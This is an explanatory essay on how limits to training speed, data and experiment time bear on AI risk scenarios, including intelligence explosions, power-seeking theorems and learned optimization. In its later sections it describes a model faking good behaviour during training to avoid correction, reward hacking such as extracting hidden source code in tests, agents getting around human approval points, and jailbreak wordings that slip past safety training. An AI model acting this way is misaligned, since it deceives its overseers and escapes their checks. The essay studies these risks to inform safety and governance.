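Smin is the smallest number of training steps needed to reach a given loss, using huge batches. Emin is the smallest number of examples or tokens needed to reach the same loss, using tiny batches. The critical batch size is Emin/Smin, and a run at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data.

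Suppose Smin is 50,000 steps and Emin is 500 billion tokens, so the critical batch size is 10 million tokens. Suppose also that the developer always adds enough chips to finish a step in five seconds:

| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 550,000 | 0.55 trillion | 32 days |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 1 trillion | 5.8 days |
| 100 million | 55,000 | 5.5 trillion | 3.2 days |
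| 1 billion | 50,500 | 50.5 trillion | 2.9 days |

Using ten times as many chips saves 26 days between the first and second rows, but only six hours between the third and fourth, where it also takes nine times more data. Even with unlimited chips, training would take almost three days.

The critical batch size grows as the loss falls, and Hanlin Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that it depends mainly on the amount of training data, not on the size of the model. Meta raised the batch size from 4 million to 16 million tokens while training Llama 3.1. Larger runs can therefore use more chips efficiently, which is partly why run times have not grown as fast as compute.

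### Moving data between chips

The other way to save time is to shorten each step by dividing the same batch among more chips. Each chip then does less arithmetic between messages, and with enough chips, they spend most of their time waiting for data from one another. Each step also has to run forward and then backward through all the layers of the network, and no layer can start until the one before it has finished.

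The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers. If chips must exchange data four times per layer in each direction, and each exchange takes ten microseconds, the rough lower limit for a training step is about ten milliseconds. The Llama run had over a million steps of about five seconds each. At ten milliseconds per step, they would take around three hours. Today's runs are far from this limit because reaching it would take hundreds of times more chips, and almost all of them would be idle most of the time.

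Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated in 2024 that in three-month training runs, data movement would begin to reduce chip efficiency noticeably above about 10^28 operations, and that runs above 10^31 would be infeasible with the technology of the time. Llama 3.1 used about 260 times less than the lower figure. With fivefold growth a year, the largest runs would reach that figure in about three and a half years, around the end of 2027. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that larger batches, or networks with fewer and wider layers, could make the limits much higher.

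### Long attempts in sequence

Reinforcement learning adds another delay, because the model must finish an attempt before it can learn from the result. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of a million tokens takes 2.8 hours. A thousand training steps, run one after another, would then take 116 days, even with enough chips to run all of each step's attempts at once.

Developers reduce the delay by letting the model begin new attempts before earlier ones have finished. If eight steps can overlap, the 116 days shrink to about two weeks. But the model then learns from attempts made by slightly older versions of itself, which makes training less stable if those versions are too far out of date.

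This limit tightens as tasks get longer. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, a 40-hour task takes it eight hours, and a thousand training steps in sequence would take 11 months. Developers can avoid much of this delay by training on shorter tasks and relying on the skills to carry over to longer ones, or by rewarding progress partway through. Neither helps when the task itself involves waiting, such as for the result of a laboratory experiment.

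### Why AlphaZero needed only hours

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and finished training after nine. It took 700,000 steps in those nine hours, or about 22 a second, while a step in the Llama run took around five seconds. AlphaZero's network was thousands of times smaller than Llama's, so each step needed much less arithmetic.

Its practice games were also very short. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate 44 million games in nine hours, which is less than four seconds of chip time per game. The program could therefore learn from its latest games almost at once.

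A language model that practises on small programming problems has a similar advantage, since a computer can check each answer within seconds, but an agent learning to run research projects lacks this advantage when each project takes a week.

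## What do these limits mean for AI risk scenarios?

AI research that accelerates itself, a machine that quickly masters biology, and an agent that hacks a hospital next week depend on different properties of learning, so slow or wasteful learning could rule out one of these dangers without affecting the others. Much of the public argument is about how such scenarios would come about. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to map the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what, and rarely about current facts.

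### When AI research speeds itself up

In a software intelligence explosion, each improvement in AI speeds up the next one by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, states this as a condition on algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Suppose efficiency rises by 1 per cent while the numbers of human researchers and chips stay the same, and the amount of progress per month then rises by x per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if x is above 1, while each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last if x is below 1.

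Two effects add up to x. First, past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and in industries from farming to chip-making this effect is well below 1. Second, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models do more research. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raises research progress by 0.8 per cent. The second effect then adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If past discoveries contribute 0.5, x is 0.9, and the process dies out even though AI is doing much of the research.

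A shortage of data could merely delay such an explosion, or it could prevent one. In this example, the first doubling takes 12 months if data cause no trouble:

| Months needed for each doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.8 | 12.0 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| x = 1.2 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| x = 1.2, but every doubling takes 50% longer | 18.0 | 15.7 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
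| x = 1.2, but the delay factor grows by 20% per doubling | 12.0 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 13.7 |

A constant handicap makes every step slower but leaves the acceleration intact. A handicap that grows can cancel it.

### Davidson's four bottlenecks

Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that data shortages belong in the third row. He considers four of them.

Critics say AI would need millions of examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Davidson replies that the collecting would come after the explosion, once AI had designed a learning algorithm that needed as few examples as a person does. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

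Another objection is that progress has relied on exponential growth in training data. Davidson answers that forecasts of an explosion extrapolate software progress, which means getting the same capability from less compute and data. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments.

The limit on data quality is harder to dismiss. Developers now improve data by filtering text, paying experts and building practice tasks from software that people have already written. An AI that surpassed the experts would have to produce better examples than any that exist. Davidson accepts that this would slow progress, but he thinks AI could produce such examples by spending longer on each one and by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

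He calls the last bottleneck a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned to understand the Transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs. If AI invented a successor, no such material would exist, and a model that learns inefficiently would not learn much from a few papers. The AI might then fall below human level at research on its own invention. It could write the missing tutorials itself until its learning methods improved enough to do without them, but this would take time and compute.

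Davidson would be surprised if all this made the explosion take more than twice as long. He counts from when a company's AI systems can make as much research progress alone as its human researchers can alone, so his estimate doesn't cover when an explosion might begin. He thinks data shortages might significantly delay that starting point, because there is plenty of data on programming but little on research judgement.

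His argument also assumes that the handicap is about the same at every stage. He gives reasons for this but no measurements. If research became harder to check as it became more advanced, the handicap would grow, as in the last row of the table.

Davidson raises a stronger objection to the explosion than any of the four data bottlenecks, and he classes it as a shortage of compute. Some improvements work better in larger training runs, which an explosion on fixed hardware would not have. He writes that if this made algorithmic progress half as fast, it would halve the parameter that determines whether progress accelerates, and "could very plausibly block" an explosion. In Hans Gundlach's experiments, most of the savings in compute since 2012 depended on scale, which makes this a serious possibility.

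### Practice needs real problems

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that an AI could automate its own research and still be bad at most other things. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep improving on its developers' tests without gaining the abilities the tests are supposed to measure.

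He starts by observing that models become good at what they practise. For most jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people took and how they turned out. Training on such text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the text is the work itself. Even a thousandfold improvement in sample efficiency would not help where no relevant data exist.

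Reed also doubts that simulation can fill the gap. A system cut off from the real task cannot easily check whether its simulation is accurate. Even in programming, he notes, the software's maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults. Other information does not exist until somebody acts. For example, nobody knows how customers will respond to a new product before it goes on sale, and the customers may not know themselves.

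Davidson agrees that AI would need data from real jobs, so much of the dispute is about how long collecting it would take. Reed told Transformer that AI research itself depends on knowledge nobody has written down, including how to make the chips. He imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera for months, followed by a failed first attempt and more delays, which together could lengthen the takeoff by several years.

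Peter McIntyre's experience supports part of this. His company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments for several leading AI developers. He told Transformer that the work depends on scarce experts, and that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop". But he was describing current methods, so his evidence applies mainly to the period before an explosion.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel offers indirect evidence that data matter more than algorithms. He cites an estimate by Epoch that open models are only four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can train on the answers of a rival's model but cannot copy its unpublished training methods, so he infers that data drive most progress. If he is right, part of the "algorithmic progress" that forecasts of an explosion extrapolate is really better data, which Davidson considers quite plausible. The inference is not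 very secure, because published papers, researchers who change employers and independent discoveries could also keep the gap short.

### Do learning algorithms transfer?

Davidson's case depends most on the claim that learning algorithms transfer between fields even where trained networks do not. The same method trained AlphaZero to play both chess and Go. Engineers developed the Transformer for text, and it now works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped the human brain for life on the savannah, yet people learn string theory. An AI could develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, such as accounting software or a video game, and keep the versions that work on both.

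These successes are real, but people remember them more than the failures. For example, the AlphaZero method did no better than guessing at Nim with seven heaps, and gradient descent cannot learn long parity problems. Of the successes, the human example is the most convincing, because evolution never selected humans for their ability to do physics.

A learning algorithm that transfers to a new field still has to gather experience there. It can learn a lot from a hundred decisions made in the morning if the results arrive by lunchtime. But recordings of 1,000 executives over four months would contain about 300 years of meetings without showing how any five-year investment made in that time turned out. Davidson's timetable is therefore most plausible for jobs with quick feedback, while Reed's is more plausible where results take years or depend on what other people decide.

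*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows for this split by separating two kinds of AI capability. "Narrow" capability helps improve algorithms, while "broad" capability helps with the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability contributes to recursive self-improvement, so AI research could accelerate while AI's skill at running companies does not.

A narrow explosion could still be dangerous. Davidson expects developers to train such systems on cybersecurity as well, because it is close to AI research and skills carry over between the two. Even if Reed is right about companies and drones, a data centre full of automated researchers could produce an extremely capable hacker.

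### How strong is the feedback so far?

One rough estimate suggests that AI does not yet speed up AI research enough for an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, research productivity would multiply by about 3.3 a year with a gain of 9 per cent per point, and by about 7 with a gain of 15 per cent.

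The 9 per cent figure has been rising, so it may not stay below the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They do not find any of the evidence for possible bottlenecks overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

*RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude now writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the first release of its programming agent. Anthropic also says that code output per person has risen to eight times its earlier level. These are the company's own counts, and they measure how much code is written rather than how much research is done. If programming took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only 1.8 times as fast. The researcher would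 still have to choose experiments and wait for chips to run them.

The same arithmetic can produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls to 50.5% of what it was, so efficiency slightly less than doubles, and further improvements to that process save almost nothing. Progress can continue only if AI also learns to improve the other process.

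We cannot tell from the pace of progress alone whether a self-sustaining loop has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a number for AI research similar to the one epidemiologists use to describe how many people each patient infects. When the number is above 1, improvements amplify one another. The loop can cross this threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid below it, for example because developers buy more chips.

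An explosion that uses only fixed hardware is also the hardest kind to start. In practice, better AI earns money, which pays for more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic loop. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. Real growth would reach physical limits first, but the result shows how a modest contribution from the rest of the economy could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not.

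### A different algorithm

All these estimates extrapolate from today's methods. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of algorithm, one much closer to the brain's. He argues that the human cortex uses one fairly uniform learning algorithm for language, vision and science, and that its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome. Researchers have not found this algorithm yet. He believes that language models lack it and make up for this with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

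If someone did find the approach, Byrnes thinks the limits on data and compute would suddenly fall away. He guesses that a system of human ability could learn from scratch on about one gaming graphics card, and might reach adult level in a couple of weeks. Once the approach looked clearly relevant to general intelligence, getting to superintelligence might take no more than two years and 30 person-years of work, and possibly much less. This would not require AI to improve itself. Tens of thousands of groups could afford the hardware, so regulators who watched only the largest data centres would miss most of them. He guesses that general intelligence will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but adds that nobody really knows.

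The brain is good evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, but weaker evidence that it would arrive so suddenly. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely make leaps that could have happened years earlier, though he can name a few, such as wheels on suitcases. His training time also depends on where the experience comes from. Fitting 18 years into two weeks means learning almost 500 times faster than a child. A program can read and practise in simulation at that speed, but conversations with people and physical events can't be sped up that much. Many copies would have to collect real-world experience in parallel, or simulation would have to replace most of it.

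Developments since he wrote the essay in June 2025 count somewhat against his view of language models. He thought they lacked the ability to work out unfamiliar things, but GPT-6 Astra has since learned most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 without instructions. However, it did so within single conversations, which falls well short of the years of self-directed work he has in mind. Evidence that today's systems learn inefficiently cannot refute his scenario, because it is part of his reason for expecting a better algorithm.

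### When the world has to answer

Many catastrophe scenarios involve new technology, such as an engineered disease or tiny machines, so an AI would have to discover things about the physical world. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that self-modification cannot supply the data this takes. He starts from a formula in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = effort spent on improvement / resistance to improvement

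If a system's effort grows with its intelligence and the resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance grows too, growth can be much slower. Suppose the effort is 2I and the resistance is I + 10, where I is intelligence. The rate of growth, which is effort divided by resistance, is 1 when I is 10, 1.8 when I is 90 and 1.98 when I is 990. It never exceeds 2, so intelligence grows steadily but does not explode.

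Benthall then looks at prediction, which almost any plan requires. A system that predicts by Bayes' rule can improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from a better prior or getting better data. Accuracy can't improve once it is perfect, and the hardware limits speed. The prior is by definition whatever the system believes before it sees data, so the system has no intelligent way to improve it, and data have to come from outside.

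The argument shows that limits exist, but not where they are. Today's systems may be very far from using their data perfectly, and an AI could improve a lot before it came close. Pretraining can also turn old data into a better starting point for new tasks. Benthall says his argument is not decisive. It is most persuasive where the relevant observation has never been made, as with the webcam that could not distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's.

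A newer model puts numbers on the time that experiments take. In Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, an agent repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the candidates would work, the chance that a test succeeds is

p = β + (1 − β) × r

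Suppose one candidate in 100 works and a project requires 20 successive discoveries:

| | Strong agent (β = 0.9) | Weak agent (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a test succeeds | 90.1% | 10.9% |
| Expected number of tests | 22 | 183 |
| Total time if a test takes a month | 22 months | 15 years |
| Total time if a test takes a minute | 22 minutes | 3 hours |

The strong agent is 8.3 times faster in both cases. As working candidates become rarer, its advantage approaches but never exceeds 0.9/0.1, or 9. Even an agent that always chose correctly would need 20 tests, so the project would take 20 months if each test took a month.

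The ceiling of 9 depends entirely on the two values of β. If the weak agent picked the best hypothesis only one time in 1,000, the ceiling would be 900. The model also assumes that intelligence affects only which hypothesis is tested next. But a clever scientist can design a test that rules out half of the candidates at once, and so find the right one among 1,000 in about ten tests instead of hundreds. An AI could also run many experiments in parallel. The minimum time is a more dependable result, because a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last takes at least as long as the experiments themselves, however good the agent is.

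This protection is weak where tests are fast. Luuk treats attacks on software, financial fraud and new algorithms as the main exception, because they all allow trial and error at the speed of a computer. Deliberate delays can help there. If the 22-minute project also required approval from a person who replied after a day, the strong agent would need a little over 24 hours and the weak one about 27, so the advantage would almost disappear. In Luuk's simulations, adding ten such approval points in the digital case cut the strong agent's advantage from 8.6 to 2.8. An agent that got around the approvals would keep its full advantage.

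### Power-seeking without perfect training

In a separate group of arguments, people infer what a system will do from what would be optimal. A small example shows how the theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, work. An agent stands before two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, being switched off. The right door leads to a room from which the agent can reach any of three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes gets a random reward from the same range, the best one is behind the right door three times out of four. With 99 outcomes on the right, it would be there 99 per cent of the time.

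The theorems extend this to larger environments with a similar symmetry. For most possible reward functions, the optimal policy keeps more options open, which usually means staying switched on and often means acquiring resources.

Training does not have to reach the optimum for a result like this to hold, as Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022). Suppose the agent at the doors accepts any outcome that is good enough and chooses among those at random. Because the rewards are random, it is equally likely to end up with any of the four outcomes, so it still takes the right door three times out of four. If it picked a door at random half the time, it would take the right door 62.5 per cent of the time. The tendency comes from the number of options and from the fact that different rewards lead the agent to different outcomes.

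A better objection is that developers do not choose rewards at random. If they reward a system for shutting down when asked, they favour policies that take the left door. The theorems cover most reward functions, but finding out which policies real training produces requires studying that training. Proving that networks stop short of the optimum would not show which policies they learn.

Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward, but does not necessarily give the trained system reward as its goal. If a model solves thousands of mathematics problems during training and never interferes with the grader, training never reinforces interference, even if interfering would have earned a higher score. So even if the best policy would seize control of the reward, the trained agent will not necessarily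 try to.

Turner's argument does not remove the danger. If a model happens to find a way to cheat during training and gets a reward for it, training strengthens the cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code in METR's tests, which shows that a strong model can find such methods. The argument also applies less well to programs that explicitly search for actions with a high predicted reward, as EfficientZero V2 does.

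In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues describe how training could produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and how that goal could differ from the training objective. The agent that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin is a simple example of this mismatch, whether or not it searched. In a worse case, a model with a different goal would detect that it is in training and behave well so that its developers do not change it.

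That scenario requires a capable network, but not an optimal one. Better convergence would not rule it out, because a deceptive model and an honest one could both get a perfect score. Without the assumption of optimal training, we can no longer confidently predict a specific act, such as seizing the reward mechanism. The more general concern remains that a competent system might pursue the wrong goal and resist correction.

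Some safety proposals also depend on training reaching the best solution. If training stops well short of it, the guarantee that Bengio and colleagues hope to get from their non-acting system is correspondingly weaker.

### Harm from skills that agents already have

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Such tests do not change a model's weights, so the agents relied on programming and hacking skills from earlier training and on what they could find out about their targets during the tests. They could use those skills immediately, regardless of how many examples they had needed to learn them.

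Luuk separates three routes to harm: discovering something new, applying existing know-how, and simply having access. Only discovery depends on further learning. An agent with a password and a known method of attack doesn't need to discover anything, and an agent with permission to delete a database can do damage by mistake. Limits on sample efficiency therefore give no protection against the last two routes once a developer has paid for the training. Restricting what agents can access works better, for instance by giving them only the permissions a task requires and having a second person approve critical actions.

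People can also deliberately use these skills against others. A criminal who rents a model or copies an open one benefits from training that someone else has already paid for, and can run many copies at once. The model can be far from optimal, as long as it finds a weakness before the defenders fix it.

### Imperfect training as a danger in itself

A system that falls short of the optimum can be more dangerous because its behaviour is harder to predict. If a program reliably played perfectly, an engineer could work out its move from the rules of the game, but nobody could have used the rules of Go to predict that KataGo would misjudge a ring of stones.

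Rare faults are easy to miss in testing. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one situation out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 random situations has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. If customers then use the agent a million times a day, it will do something harmful about ten times a day. Retraining can replace one rare fault with another, so a developer would have to test each new version.

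Safety training has the same weakness as any other training. A model may learn to refuse dangerous requests in almost every form that its developers tried, and still comply with an odd wording they never thought of. An attacker can search for that wording, as the adversary searched for KataGo's weakness.
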